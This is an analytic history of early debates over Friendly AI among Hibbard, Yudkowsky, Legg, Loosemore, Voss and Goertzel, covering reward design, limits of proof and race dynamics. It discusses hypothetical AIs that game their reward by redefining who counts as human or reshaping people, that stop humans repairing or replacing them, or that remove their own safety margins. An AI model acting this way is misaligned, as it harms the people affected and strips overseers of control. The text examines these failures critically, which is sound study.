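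### Hibbard's complaints and Yudkowsky's replies

Hibbard replied on 5 June 2006 with three complaints:

1. He had never proposed using the kind of neural network in the Army story, so its failure said nothing about his idea.
2. Yudkowsky had assumed a poor implementation. By the time anyone could build a superintelligence, they could also build a recogniser more accurate than any human, which tiny smiley faces would not fool.
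3. He had replaced the idea in 2004, and Yudkowsky should criticise the newer version.

In *Reinforcement Learning as a Context for Integrating AI Research* (2004), Hibbard proposed two sets of learning processes. The first learns to recognise humans and their happiness, and is rewarded when the people it currently recognises as human agree with it. The second learns how to act in the world, and is rewarded for human happiness as recognised by the first. Hibbard considered this safer than a fixed recogniser because the world would keep changing, especially under the influence of machines.

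He also suggested counting dead people as having the lowest possible level of happiness, so that the machine could not gain by letting unhappy people die. But if the machine cannot prevent death, everyone born will eventually spend far longer at the lowest score than they spent alive. A machine that gives most weight to the long term, as Hibbard wanted, might then have a reason to prevent births.

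Yudkowsky answered the next day. He said the book's editors had asked him to quote particular people. He added that Hibbard had published the idea in a journal, while others had made similar mistakes only in conversation or by email. He would have preferred to use AIXI, as he had with Goertzel, but it would have taken too long to explain. He offered to add a footnote linking to any response Hibbard wrote.

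Yudkowsky replied to the first complaint that the fault was common to supervised learning, in which a program learns from labelled examples, and reinforcement learning. Hibbard could always appeal to a different algorithm, but he had not shown one that avoided the problem. Yudkowsky replied to the second that a network the size of a galaxy would have made the same mistake about the tanks if it had learned from the same photographs. The mistake looks foolish only to someone who knows what the programmers wanted. He wrote that "The AI *is* the code", so it does not inspect the code and hand it back if the code does the wrong thing.

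Yudkowsky also argued that a young AI would never be corrected for counting molecular smiley faces as smiles, because it could not yet make them. Once it could, its programmers' frowns would be too few to outweigh the smiley faces. The tank story is a poor comparison here because the Pentagon could safely test the network under new conditions, find the fault and return it. Nobody can safely run the corresponding test on a superintelligence, since the new condition is that it has the power to remake the galaxy.

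Yudkowsky saw no relevant difference between the old and new designs, and thought the 2004 passage would only be harder for outsiders to understand. He later imagined molecular speakers playing "Yes! Good job!" in place of the people whose agreement the 2004 machine was supposed to seek.

### Whether the fault is general

On 7 June Hibbard asked Yudkowsky whether he thought reinforcement learning must fail at intelligence, or could produce intelligence but must fail at Friendliness. Hibbard argued that the Army's network had not been intelligent enough, and that the machine in the smiley-face example was supposedly clever enough to run the galaxy yet could not tell a drawing from a person. He now repudiated hard-wired recognition, though he was not sure it would inevitably fail. He wanted Yudkowsky to criticise a stronger design, one that recognised humans and their emotions as accurately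 as any human and kept relearning how to do so.

Yudkowsky replied on 12 June that he was talking about Friendliness. He said that discriminating between two things is different from classifying them. Any computer can discriminate between a smiling person and a smiley face, because the two images contain different pixels. Classifying them means deciding whether both belong in the group called "smile", and the images do not contain the answer.

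In his example, an AI learns from 15 labelled items. Three smiles are positive examples, and 12 dogs, cats, boats and cars are negative ones. After becoming a superintelligence, it meets 18 new items, including two smiles and three smiley faces. A rule that accepts only the smiles fits all the training labels, and so does one that also accepts the smiley faces. There are 2^18, or 262,144, ways to divide the new items into positive and negative, and the training labels alone rule out none of them. To choose between them, the AI needs an inductive bias, a built-in tendency to prefer some rules to others. More computing power could let it consider more rules, but would not make it prefer the one its programmers had in mind.

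In his last reply, on 15 June, Hibbard wrote that reinforcement learning is a way of stating a problem, and that many algorithms might solve it, including ones nobody had discovered. He counted evolution, the scientific method and the human brain as examples. He argued that people broadly agree about what is human, and that a sufficiently intelligent machine would learn to agree with them if it were rewarded for doing so when it learned categories. If reinforcement learning could not produce intelligence, as Yudkowsky had said in passing, then Hibbard considered the danger moot.

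Yudkowsky was right that training examples never fully determine how to classify new cases, whatever algorithm the learner uses. This is true of children too, yet they see only a limited number of smiles and still end up agreeing with other people about most new ones. Some inductive biases therefore do produce the human answer, at least in human brains. Whether a machine shares them depends on its algorithm and its training, and Yudkowsky had not specified either. He had shown that builders can't take the right classification for granted, but he hadn't shown that they would get smiley faces.

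Hibbard could not specify an algorithm either, and this was a bigger problem for him because he was proposing a design. In the chapter draft of 31 August, where he thanked Hibbard for his comments, Yudkowsky (2006) wrote that not knowing how to build a Friendly AI need not be deadly if the builders know that they don't know. He saw the danger in mistakenly believing that the AI would be friendly. By that standard, Hibbard needed to support his confidence in a future recogniser, and the success of human brains provided only part of that support.

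Hibbard (2006) pointed out in *Reply to AIRisk*, a web page, that even simple networks can learn to distinguish smiley faces from human ones. He accused Yudkowsky of a "preference for drama over reason". Yudkowsky later cited the page in a footnote, as he had promised. Trainers could add smiley faces to the negative examples, but they would first have to think of them, and then of every other substitute a superintelligence might find. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Magical Categories*, gave the example of a very realistic tiny sculpture of a face. He thought the general problem could be solved, but not by patching it one case at a time.

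### Recognising happiness and rewarding it

Hibbard and Yudkowsky often argued as if whether a machine can tell a smile from happiness would settle whether its reward depends on happiness. The first question is about what the machine knows, and the second is about what it tries to bring about. Hibbard thought Yudkowsky's machine was impossibly stupid, but, as with the mannequins, it can know the difference and still be rewarded for smiles.

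This could happen in the 2001 design, because its hard-wired recogniser would stay as it was while the rest of the machine became superintelligent. A brilliant planner could still get its reward from a crude recogniser, since the programmers built the two at different times and only the planner kept learning.

The 2004 design is better in this respect, because the recogniser can improve along with the rest of the machine. But the recogniser improves by seeking agreement from whoever it currently recognises as human. The machine could therefore earn more reward by counting things that always agree with it as human, such as Yudkowsky's speakers, and by no longer counting people who object. Hibbard's answer on 15 June assumed that the machine's reward was agreement with humans, but in his design the machine decided who the humans were.

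Yudkowsky argued in *Magical Categories* that even an AI with exactly the right concept of a human smile would go wrong, by wiring people's faces into permanent smiles and making copies. Better recognition would not prevent this, because those smiles would be on human faces. The 2004 design was supposed to reward happiness rather than smiles, so this example does not refute it, but rewarding happiness has a similar problem.

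Robin Lee Powell, another SL4 member, had raised it on 7 June, saying the machine would find the pleasure centres in people's brains and leave them switched on. Hibbard replied that the machine should seek long-term life satisfaction, not immediate pleasure. He said it would recognise such satisfaction as people do, in those who are active and have love, friends and meaningful work. He asked why the machine would do something to people that Powell could clearly see they would not want. Powell answered, "Because *I* care about what people say they want", and said that Hibbard's AI cared only about what made them happy.

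Hibbard said that what people say is an important part of how they express their emotions, so the machine would take it into account. This works only while people can still object. If the machine first changed them to be easily satisfied, they would then truthfully tell it that they were satisfied. It could predict that they would refuse the change and go ahead anyway, because a few days of protest would count for little against decades of satisfaction, and for even less given Hibbard's emphasis on the long term.

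### What Hibbard later conceded

In September 2012 Hibbard acknowledged a very similar error. He wrote that an AI built to his plan would modify humans to make it easier to give them long-term life satisfaction. He said this was true of the versions he had published in 2001, 2004 and 2008, so the 2004 revision had not removed the fault. His new paper, *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors*, superseded all three.

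Hibbard still considered the argument about smiley faces mistaken, but called it moot now that he had admitted what he saw as the true error. It is reasonable to distinguish the two. Yudkowsky's chapter separated philosophical failure, which means choosing the wrong target, from technical failure, which means wrongly expecting a system to work outside the conditions of its tests. It used Hibbard's design as an example of technical failure. The error Hibbard admitted was a philosophical failure, since his machine could recognise satisfaction correctly and still do terrible things to produce it.

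Even so, the concession undermines the defence he had relied on since 2003, that an intelligent machine with a long view would understand what makes people happy and act accordingly. The machine in his 2012 account understands people well enough to redesign them. Hibbard described the error as one case of a general problem with reinforcement learning, citing Hutter's 2005 book and Daniel Dewey's 2011 paper, *Learning What to Value*. Both works were theoretical, so he could recognise the fault without anyone building the machine.

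## Objections from Peter Voss, Shane Legg and Richard Loosemore

Theory alone exposed a fault in Hibbard's design before anyone had built it. Showing in advance that a design has no fatal fault is much harder, and two other researchers who wanted AGI built, Shane Legg and Richard Loosemore, doubted that the Institute could do it. In 2006 Legg tried to prove that nobody could do it for a powerful AI. Loosemore thought proof was the wrong thing to ask for, and expected the first AI to choose compassion once it understood its own mind. Peter Voss had objected by 2003, perhaps only because he thought the work could wait.

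People who reject the first-try requirement may believe that a fatal mistake is unlikely, or that it is likely but no design made beforehand could prevent it. Only the first belief is in itself a reason to go ahead.

### Voss and the question of when to start

The evidence for Voss's views in these years is thin. On 14 May 2003, Durant Schoon wrote that nobody should try to build a mind unless someone could find a way to make an AI competent to choose values for its successors. He attributed this view to Yudkowsky, shared it himself, and named Voss and Goertzel as opponents. He added that the disagreement might be about when to work on Friendliness, not whether to. He thought it depended on how cautious people wanted to be and how seriously they took the chance of a danger arising too quickly for humans to correct.

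Schoon was arguing for the other side and did not give Voss's reasons. His message does not show whether Voss expected an AI to learn good values from its teachers or expected greater intelligence to bring better morality. If intelligence improved morality, an AI would outgrow its makers' mistakes and starting late on Friendliness would do little harm, but starting late could be fatal if good values had to come from teachers. Schoon also did not say how much control Voss wanted humans to keep during development.

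If Voss only wanted to start later, he may have been closer to Yudkowsky than the word "opposing" suggests. He ran a company, and Yudkowsky had allowed commercial projects to add each safeguard one step before they needed it. Both would then have had to recognise the last safe moment to begin, which is much easier in a soft takeoff.

### What Legg tried to prove

Legg was a doctoral student of Hutter's and later co-founded the AI company DeepMind. According to Artir (2016), in *On the possible futility of Friendly AI research*, a blog post, he once thought he had the sketch of a proof that nobody could prove an AI Friendly, but it turned out not to be solid. One of Artir's readers outlined the main idea, which has three steps:

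1. A proof that an AI is both powerful and safe would include a proof that it is powerful.
2. Because of limits like those Gödel found in arithmetic, nobody can prove that a sufficiently powerful AI is powerful.
3. Therefore nobody can prove that it is both powerful and safe.

A separate theorem in Legg's doctoral thesis lends some support to the second step. It concerns programs that predict the next bit in a sequence of ones and zeros. The complexity of a sequence is the length of the shortest program that produces it. Legg showed that very powerful predictors must themselves be complex, and that although they exist, no one can discover them by mathematical analysis.

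A predictor that can learn every sequence of complexity up to n must have a complexity of roughly n or more, because every predictor p fails on some sequence that is hardly more complex than p itself. To produce such a sequence, a program only has to run p and write the opposite of each bit it predicts. The predictor gets every bit wrong, so it never learns the sequence.

Suppose mathematicians could prove that a particular predictor p learns every sequence of complexity up to a million bits. A short program could then find such a predictor by checking every possible proof in turn until it reached one of this kind. If the axioms and the search procedure took up 10,000 bits (an invented figure), writing the number "one million" would add only a few dozen more. The program would then describe the predictor in little more than 10,000 bits, although the predictor's complexity is about a million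 bits. That is impossible, so no such proof exists, provided that the axioms prove only true statements.

This does limit what builders can prove about an AI's abilities. But the theorem is about predictors that can learn every sequence up to some level of complexity, and an AI could be dangerous without being nearly so versatile. Builders also don't need to prove that their AI is powerful. Artir's reader pointed out that they could assume it is and try to prove that it would then be safe. For instance, a programmer can prove that a chess program that checks every move against the rules will never make an illegal one, without proving that it plays well.

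The chess programmer can work from rules that define exactly which moves are legal. Nobody had an equally exact definition of Friendliness, so Yudkowsky did not yet have a statement to prove. Because of the gap in Legg's argument, the Institute's project remained possible in principle, but it was no closer to success.

The same reader questioned whether builders needed proof at all, since people confidently use laptops without proof that they won't burst into flames. Artir agreed that reasonable assurance might be enough, and compared it to designing a bridge for one and a half times the expected load. But he thought a superintelligence would be harder to secure this way, because it could see the safety margin as part of itself and decide to remove it.

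Even a sound proof of Legg's claim would have counted against the Institute's method but not against its warning. Goertzel's comparison to the weather had the same limitation, so builders who wanted to go ahead still needed an argument that waiting would be worse.

### Legg on the race to build AGI

Legg raised an objection in the autumn of 2008, in the comments on Yudkowsky's essay *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*. Yudkowsky explained there that he had recognised in late 2002 what his own 1997 proposals would really have done. He concluded that he could only have been saved by refusing to proceed until he positively knew it was safe.

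Legg understood Yudkowsky's plan as finding an extremely robust solution to Friendliness before building a powerful AGI. He thought this was risky because researchers would probably miss important things without a concrete AGI design. He also thought solving Friendliness would take longer than building the first powerful AGI, so someone else would probably build one first. He wrote that the Institute was one small group working on a harder version of the problem with fewer of the available methods.

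Yudkowsky answered that Friendly AI problems are AGI problems with large parts of the solution space ruled out as unstable. He wrote that builders cannot add doing the right thing as a module, because "it is the AI". He compared the task to a blank wall that researchers must climb however little time they have. Doing better than their rivals would not be enough to get them over it, he argued, and they would not even see the wall until they stopped looking at their rivals.

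Legg did not think the danger was small. He said most AI researchers he talked to about safety thought the idea was "nuts", including those who expected superintelligent machines within a few decades. If somebody was going to switch one on, he preferred a machine that would "only probably kill us" to one that almost certainly would. He therefore aimed to make the first powerful AGI as safe as possible. He was also thinking about a fairly near future. Wood (2009), in *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020's*, described a talk Legg gave in London a year later, which ended with a scenario for the early 2020s.

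Legg's plan depends on whether a moderate amount of safety work makes success moderately likely, as an invented example shows. Suppose a careful project has a 5% chance of finishing first and would then succeed 90% of the time, while its reckless rivals would succeed 1% of the time if they finished first. The overall chance of a good outcome is 0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.01, or about 5.5%. If the project hurries, it might have a 40% chance of finishing first and a 20% chance of then succeeding, which raises the total to 8.6%. But if hurrying cuts its chance of success to 2%, the total falls to 1.4%.

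Vladimir Nesov, another commenter, argued that it does not. If someone has found the first 100 bits of a 150-bit key, he wrote, ten more are useless without the other 40. Those ten bits would make a correct guess 1,024 times more likely, but the chance would still be only about one in a trillion. He would count a plan with a known 1% chance of success as a design for Friendly AI, though perhaps not a very good one, and would use it if disaster were otherwise 99.9% certain. He objected to builders who had only a feeling that their chances were good.

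Nesov's comparison works if every part of an AI's values has to be right at once. Many other machines become safer even when only some of their faults are repaired. If an aircraft has five independent faults, each with a 50% chance of causing a crash, it has about a 3% chance of landing safely. Repairing three of the faults raises this to 25%. Legg's argument depended on AGI being more like the aircraft. Nesov thought it was more like the key, because human morality is complex and he thought it would not appear in an AI's mind spontaneously. That is a good reason not to expect an AI to get the right values by luck, but it doesn't show that nearly correct values would be as bad as random ones.

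On the problem of rivals, Yudkowsky hoped and expected that people able enough to build AGI would understand the danger first and stop, as he had. He wrote that "there really is an upper bound on how smart you can be" and still charge ahead, but admitted he was generalising from one case. Another reader objected that intelligent people may be willing to take greater risks with other people's lives, or may work for institutions that press them to do so. Legg was himself a difficulty for Yudkowsky's hope, because he took the danger seriously and still wanted to build AGI.

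### Loosemore on an AI that chooses its own motives

Loosemore, a cognitive scientist, gave a more optimistic reason for going ahead. In *On the dangers of AI (Phase 2)*, a message to SL4, Loosemore (2005) assumed that a seed AI would have an intelligence and an underlying motivational system that determined what gave the intelligence pleasure. The default motive would be curiosity, since an AI without it would do nothing. He thought an AI that understood its motives well enough could override them.

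Brian Atkins, a co-founder of the Institute, had asked exactly where in the software this would happen. He argued that an AI that wants only to make paperclips can understand its own mind perfectly and still not want to change that goal. Loosemore replied that under stress he sometimes shouted at his son and afterwards regretted it. He said he would permanently switch off the part of his mind that produced the anger if he could, and that this wish came from "pure self-knowledge" rather than a new motive.

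The example fits Atkins's account better than Loosemore's. He presumably regretted shouting because he cared about his son, and he cared before he examined his anger. Through self-knowledge he learned which part of his mind was causing the trouble, but a father who did not care about his son could learn the same thing and leave the anger alone.

Loosemore's main example was an AI whose only motive is curiosity. It reads about motivational systems, looks at its own blueprint, and realises that it could learn to enjoy anything. He expected it to see that possible motives, like infinite series, are either convergent or divergent. The total of a convergent series such as 1 + ½ + ¼ + … approaches a limit, while the total of a divergent series such as 1 + 1 + 1 + … keeps growing. He classed making paperclips and having no morality as divergent motives, because sooner or later they may lead the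 AI to destroy all sentient beings, even by accident. He classed compassion for sentient beings as convergent, because it restricts every motive the AI might choose later.

Loosemore thought the AI would recognise that earlier sentient beings had produced its mind, and so would side with them, though he did not claim that this was a law of nature. He wrote that with "no criteria either way" the AI would be "slightly inclined" to choose compassion. But an AI with no criteria has no reason to lean in either direction. If it favours the kind of beings that made it, or prefers rare things to common ones, it already has a preference, and he had to explain where that came from. Curiosity would not settle the matter, since a curious AI might want to study people either by preserving them or by taking them apart.

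Loosemore also left little room for correction after the first AI made its choice. He called that choice "THE hinge point" in the history of the solar system and suggested naming it the Rubicon. If the first AI chose compassion, he expected it to shut down all its rivals until it could redesign their motives. A first AI that chose something else might stop its rivals too. Loosemore therefore agreed with Yudkowsky that the first AI could settle the future permanently, and he rested his confidence on a slight inclination. He considered only one failure easy to recover from, an AI with violent motives that never came to understand itself. He thought it would thrash around the laboratory until somebody shut it down.

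Loosemore wrote that an AI's final motives were "quite probably not determined" by those it started with. If he was right, teaching an AI carefully in its infancy would give no more assurance about its final motives than programming it carefully.

### Testing designs instead of proving them

By October 2005 Loosemore was arguing with SL4 members about proof. "Proofs are for mathematicians," he wrote. He compared demanding proof about an AGI's behaviour to demanding proof that no tree could naturally evolve a red smiley face on every leaf. People can be confident that this will not happen even if they cannot prove it.

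The comparison shows that confidence does not always need proof, but our confidence about trees has a basis that builders of the first AGI would lack. People have seen many trees and know a lot about how evolution works. Evolution also has no goal of producing smiley faces. A plant breeder with powerful enough tools might produce them, and an AI that pursues a goal is more like the breeder.

In *Re: Loosemore's Proposal* (24 October 2005), Michael Wilson replied that an AGI open to formal verification would resemble ordinary software more than a living organism. This is also a useful answer to Legg, because a general limit on what anyone can prove about AIs does not stop builders from choosing a design about which they can prove something. They may have to give up designs that would be easier to build, and Legg later said that this handicap would make the Institute lose the race.

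Loosemore wanted to build and test many designs. He asked his critics when they had last built a complete AGI and tested whether their chosen local mechanisms made it stable in the real world. Nobody had, so his challenge applied equally to his own confidence. Wilson answered that trying 100 designs in a week would require very simple specifications or very similar designs. The search would then be either too coarse or far too slow for such a large range of possibilities. It could work if builders already had all the essential modules of a mind and only had to find how to connect them, but then most of the hard work would be making the modules.

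Wilson's objection is about the resources the search would need. Even a search that needed few resources could miss silent failures, and a team that kept the most stable of 100 designs might have selected one whose faults were especially hard to see.

### Many weak constraints

In *Safety of human-like motivation systems*, Loosemore (2011) gave a more definite account of how a motive could last. He described thinking as the activity of a swarm of simple agents, each of which adjusts to fit its neighbours, and called this process weak constraint relaxation. The swarm keeps moving toward more stable arrangements, but certain agents anchor it. For example, signals from the eye fix the state of some agents, and others arrange themselves around them. A diffuse motivational system anchors the swarm in a similar way, by pushing the mind to want certain things.

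Loosemore claimed on his company's website that the usual ways of controlling an AI were inherently unstable, but that builders could make the kind humans have extremely stable. If an AI started with empathy for humans, he argued, a very large number of constraints would reinforce one another and hold that empathy in place. A bizarre new motive would break too many of these constraints to take hold. Evolution had also given humans selfish and aggressive modules, which in his view made them unsafe, but builders could leave these out of an AI. The AI would then redesign itself only in ways that fitted its original empathy. He thought a cosmic ray hitting its hardware was about as likely to make it violent as one hitting a person was to give them a working third arm.

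Some invented figures show the appeal of this idea. Suppose each component of a motivational system has a 10% chance of becoming corrupted. An AI with its supergoal in a single component then has a 10% chance of going wrong. If 101 components decide by majority vote and fail independently, the AI goes wrong only if at least 51 of them fail, and the chance of that is roughly one in a trillion trillion. But if one mistake by the builders would corrupt all 101, and the chance of that mistake is 10%, the extra components provide no protection against it.

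Loosemore's design therefore protects well against accidental damage but least against a wrong idea of what it means to help people. If the builders put that idea into the whole system, the constraints would preserve it as firmly as a correct one, and the AI might return to it whenever its teachers tried to change it. Yudkowsky had designed his AI to accept correction for this reason, and Loosemore's account had no equivalent.

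This account is also hard to reconcile with Loosemore's 2005 message. In the message, the AI could choose any motive in the universe, but in the 2011 account it could not depart from the motives it started with. He could have replied that an AI with only curiosity is free in a way that an empathic one is not. In that case, the AI's safety comes from what its builders put in and depends much less on its self-understanding.

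Loosemore returned to self-understanding in a later essay, *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, where he argued that the AIs in well-known disaster scenarios are logically incoherent. He thought a real AGI of this kind would probably notice the incoherence and modify itself to become more stable, and probably safer. He gave the name Doctrine of Logical Infallibility to the assumption that an AI would treat its own conclusions as beyond question. A commenter on *Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?* agreed that the doctrine was crazy but said that Friendly AI was mostly about goals, not beliefs, because an AI could correct its conclusions whenever the evidence changed and still not care about the ones that concerned human wishes.

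Hibbard's defence had failed because of the same distinction between what a machine knows and what it tries to bring about. Loosemore's objection applies better to an AI that wants to do what its makers meant, since the AI would then have a reason to investigate when they objected. But somebody would first have to build such an AI.

Loosemore and Legg therefore gave builders very different advice. Legg accepted that a fatal mistake was likely and doubted that anyone could finish a design to prevent it in time. Loosemore thought such a mistake unlikely, at first because the AI would probably choose compassion, and later because builders could give it stable empathy from the start. His later position nearly accepts the first-try requirement, since builders must choose the right motives before the constraints lock them in. If Schoon was right that Voss differed from Yudkowsky only over when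 to begin, Voss may not have denied that the danger was likely or that design could prevent it.

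## Goertzel's later case: limits of proof and stages of moral development, 2004 to 2008

Goertzel kept revising his reasons for going ahead with AGI. In 2002 he had ranked an AGI's values by how well he thought they would last, without saying when builders should stop and decide whether to continue. By February 2004 he had put a new principle at the top of the ranking and added a decision for builders to make before a takeoff. Two years later he argued that nobody could guarantee the behaviour of a system far more intelligent than its makers. By 2008 he was describing how an AGI might develop morally in stages, and he held a senior title at the Institute, whose central claim he disputed.

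### Voluntary Joyous Growth

Under the principle of Joyous Growth, an AI would maximise happiness and the universe's store of patterns, so it would have little reason to preserve people. In 2004 Goertzel added a third quantity, choice, and called the result Voluntary Joyous Growth. An AI following it would give weight to a person's wish to stay human, or even to stay unhappy.

This protection can fail when two beings want incompatible things, because the AI then sides with the one whose choice leads to more happiness and growth in the universe. If a superhuman mind wanted the matter that people live on, and could get more joy and pattern out of it than they do, the AI would side with the superhuman mind.

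Goertzel said the quantities would need weights but gave none. Suppose, with made-up scores out of 100, that a future in which humans keep the Earth rates 40 for happiness, 20 for growth and 90 for choice, while a future in which superhuman minds take it over rates 90, 95 and 30. With equal weights, the takeover scores higher, by 215 to 150. If choice counts three times as much as each of the others, the human future scores higher, by 330 to 275. Humans keep the Earth only if choice counts more than about 2.1 times as much as each of the others, and someone would have to set that weight correctly before the AI could no longer be corrected.

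Goertzel considered a stricter version, in which minds get their choices wherever possible and joy and growth are used only to settle conflicts. He rated it lower because everyone might choose to live alone in a video game forever, unhappy and never growing. The stricter version would not save the humans in this example either, because a dispute over the Earth is a conflict, so joy and growth would still decide it.

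Goertzel left compassion off the list because he thought it followed from the rest. Being good to others usually gets them to contribute to the joy and growth of the universe, and in a small tribe, people who keep their neighbours healthy improve their own chances. He admitted it was harder to see how compassion would evolve in a society as large as modern America. The tribal argument also depends on creatures needing one another, and a superintelligence might need nothing from us. In Yudkowsky's 2003 example, the selfish AI turned on its programmer once it no longer needed anything from them.

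Goertzel still thought abstract values would last longest under self-modification. He considered "Don't kill humans", like "Don't eat yellow snow", too specific to survive. He also found "humaneness", Yudkowsky's word for what humans wish they were, too messy and doubted it would last. He now added that principles in harmony with attractors found throughout the universe would survive best. He argued that the universe grows and that joyful creatures produce more joyful creatures. He expected experiments on simple self-modifying AIs to support his view.

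Evolution is weak evidence for this, since it has also produced parasites and a great deal of pain. Goertzel himself thought it natural for the old to give way to the new, but that gives little reason to expect the new to look after the old. He described the beauty of a species choosing to end itself gracefully, then said he was being deliberately outrageous.

Goertzel thought a megalomaniac AI unlikely, because somebody would probably have to program it with a lust for power. But an AI could also seek power because power helps it achieve whatever other goals it has. For example, an AI told to increase the amount of pattern in the universe could use a great deal of matter to do so.

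In December 2008 Yudkowsky wrote in *What I Think, If Not Why* that responsible builders do not make an AI that values "a bag of things that the programmers think are good ideas", such as making people happy. Goertzel's Voluntary Joyous Growth is a short list of such ideas. Goertzel had partly seen the problem, granting that his principle suited modern urban America better than many other cultures and that he was projecting his own culture onto the future.

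Goertzel objected to starting from what people want because most people believe in God. He considered this belief ethically undesirable and did not want an AGI to carry it beyond the human race. Yudkowsky's extrapolated volition need not preserve a belief just because most people hold it, since better-informed people might give it up. But Goertzel argued that to say what would make people wiser, a designer needs an ethical standard from somewhere else.

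The economist Robin Hanson made a similar point to Yudkowsky in 2008, saying that even a very indirect choice of values is still somebody's choice, and that many people would see an attempt to impose it on the world as an act of war. Yudkowsky replied that a person who divides a pie into equal shares is not on the same moral level as one who seizes all of it. This is a fair defence of his motives, but it does not settle who decides what counts as an equal share.

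Goertzel and Yudkowsky also disagreed about what counted as success. Goertzel wrote that leaving the universe a legacy of voluntary joyous growth mattered much more than whether the human race as such continued for millions of years. He had a strong personal bias towards human survival and said he would never act against his own species. Even so, he could have seen some value in a future that Yudkowsky would have considered a total loss.

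### AI Buddha and AI Big Brother

Goertzel saw two serious options. "AI Buddha" was an AGI built on a principle like Voluntary Joyous Growth and allowed to rewrite itself until it became vastly superintelligent. "AI Big Brother", which he also called the Singularity Steward, would be only somewhat smarter than people and have stability as a main goal. It would watch the world for dangerous technology, perhaps by scanning people's brains for thoughts about building self-modifying AIs. Otherwise it would leave human life roughly as it was, but with less disease and hunger. It could study more radical changes very slowly with selected scientists, but its hard-wired code would permit those changes only if it and the vast majority of humans agreed.

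He disliked this option but took it seriously because he thought doing nothing was also dangerous. With advanced genetic engineering or machines that assemble matter molecule by molecule, a moderately intelligent person might one day destroy all life on Earth. Goertzel doubted that people would give up such technology, or that education would make everyone safe to trust with it.

Goertzel called the steward a much easier engineering problem because it would not have to preserve its goals through endless rewriting. That would make goal drift easier to avoid, but the steward would still have to be right the first time, because a machine that can find and stop anyone building a rival can also stop people who want to repair or replace it. Goertzel suggested that it could depend on humans for its survival, which would give them some control over it. He also thought the most likely builder was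 a political power bloc pursuing its own interests, in which case the bloc would have that control.

He recommended that builders proceed as follows:

1. Research AIs below human level, and other technologies that could transform life, as quickly and carefully as possible.
2. Present the findings to the public and help as many people as possible to judge them.
3. If self-modifying AGI then looks too dangerous, build the steward and continue the research very slowly.
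4. If its dangers look acceptable compared with the others, build AGI as fast as possible, teach it the chosen ethics, and embody the underlying principles in its design.
5. In either case, "Hope for the best!"

The third step improved on Goertzel's 2002 position because he now said what kind of result should change his mind, such as finding that self-modifying AIs tend to become megalomaniacs. But he didn't say how much risk would be too much, and comparing the risk with other dangers makes it easy for someone in a hurry to justify going ahead. He also conceded that the experiments would have limited value, because the change they were meant to prepare for would make earlier understanding obsolete.

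The public might want a guarantee that ordinary life on Earth could continue, but Goertzel did not think anybody could easily give one. Builders could lie about this, go ahead against people's will, or persuade them to accept the risk, and he chose persuasion.

For the fourth step, he relied on both teaching and design. Teachers would set examples, scold the young AGI when it behaved badly, and spend a good part of their time studying and altering its internals. Examining the internals is a better defence against silent failure than watching behaviour alone, provided the teachers can understand what they find.

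Novamente's design would carry the same principles. The system consisted of many semi-autonomous agents that made their own choices within limits, and Goertzel thought this built the value of choice into it. The processes that created new concepts could also earn rewards for concepts that contained new patterns and were pleasant to think about. But an AGI whose parts choose freely has no more reason than any other AGI to respect the choices of people outside it.

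Goertzel's Universal Mind Simulator had a similar weakness. It would contain units that studied and simulated other minds, so that the AGI would know enough to respect them. But a machine can understand people well and still have a reason to override them, as Hibbard's design had already shown.

### What the world's complexity rules out

In 2006, Goertzel wrote an essay on how the world's complexity limits AI Friendliness. Legg tried that same year to prove that nobody could prove a powerful AI Friendly. Goertzel had been arguing about prediction on SL4 the previous September. In a passage that Michael Wilson quoted and answered, Goertzel defined an unpredictable emergent phenomenon as behaviour that someone could in principle predict from a system's parts, but only through an extremely difficult computation. An AI could therefore follow exact laws and still behave in ways that nobody was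 able to forecast.

A reconstruction of the case against guarantees has four steps:

1. Whether an AI is Friendly depends on what its actions do to people, so a guarantee must cover the world as well as the AI.
2. To prove something about the world, builders need an exact description of it, and physicists do not have a complete theory that would supply one.
3. Even with the right laws, builders could not compute how so many interacting parts will behave.
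4. A far more intelligent AI will think of actions that its makers would not, so they cannot check every case beforehand.

The second and third steps are strong objections to anyone who promises good outcomes. The fourth is weaker, because people can prove things about cases they have never checked. For example, they can prove that a chess program will never make an illegal move. The Institute's side also did not need to foresee everything. Wilson, explaining his own position and to a lesser extent the Institute's, spoke of requiring only "a certain amount of strong predictability".

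In December 2008, as in 2004, Yudkowsky wanted a guarantee about how the AI searches for actions, not about their consequences. The guarantee had to hold through a billion successive self-modifications. If the changes carried independent risks, a 99% chance of surviving all of them would require a risk of about one in 100 billion for each change, far lower than ordinary testing could establish. But a proof of this guarantee would be about the AI's code, which its builders can specify exactly, so the complexity of the weather or the economy would not rule it out.

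The narrower guarantee also protects against less, because an AI whose aim never changes can still do great harm by misjudging the world. The aim must also refer to people in some way, so builders would face part of Goertzel's problem again when they tried to state it precisely.

Goertzel's argument, like his earlier comparison with the weather, weakens every approach, including his own. It weakens his less than Yudkowsky's because Goertzel had never promised certainty.

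The argument supports AI Big Brother, the one of his two 2004 options that Goertzel liked less. Builders can learn more about a steward that is slightly smarter than they are and does not rewrite itself than about a mind that has rewritten itself many times. Goertzel had said that the steward might be best if nobody could quickly reach a confident theory of how repeated self-improvement turns out. Such a theory did not have to be a guarantee, so he could still hope to get one from experiments. Until he had one, though, his own reasoning supported the steward.

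### Raising an AGI through moral stages

Without a guarantee, much would depend on how people brought an AGI up. In *Five Ethical Imperatives and their Implications for Human-AGI Interaction* (2007), Bugaj and Goertzel asked how people should treat early AGIs ethically while also giving them good principles. They suggested that an ethical intelligence should act on a logically coherent set of principles, and that its experience should include examples of them, both in what happens to it and in what it observes. On this view, teachers who praise honesty and then deceive the AGI give it a bad lesson, even if it passes their tests.

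The following year, at a workshop of AGI-08, the first conference on artificial general intelligence, Goertzel and Stephan Vladimir Bugaj presented a theory of stages of ethical development in AGI systems. Their theory drew on three psychologists. Jean Piaget described stages in the development of children's reasoning. Lawrence Kohlberg extended the idea to moral reasoning, with a focus on justice. Carol Gilligan objected that Kohlberg had neglected care for particular people, and described a different sequence.

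| | Early | Middle | Late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Piaget, on reasoning | Children explore through sense and movement, then use words and images without consistent logic. | They reason logically about concrete things. | They reason about abstract possibilities. |
| Kohlberg, on justice | Right is whatever avoids punishment or brings a benefit. | Right is whatever wins approval or obeys the law. | Right follows from principles by which people can judge the law itself. |
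| Gilligan, on care | People look after themselves. | They look after others, often at their own expense. | They balance their own needs with those of others. |

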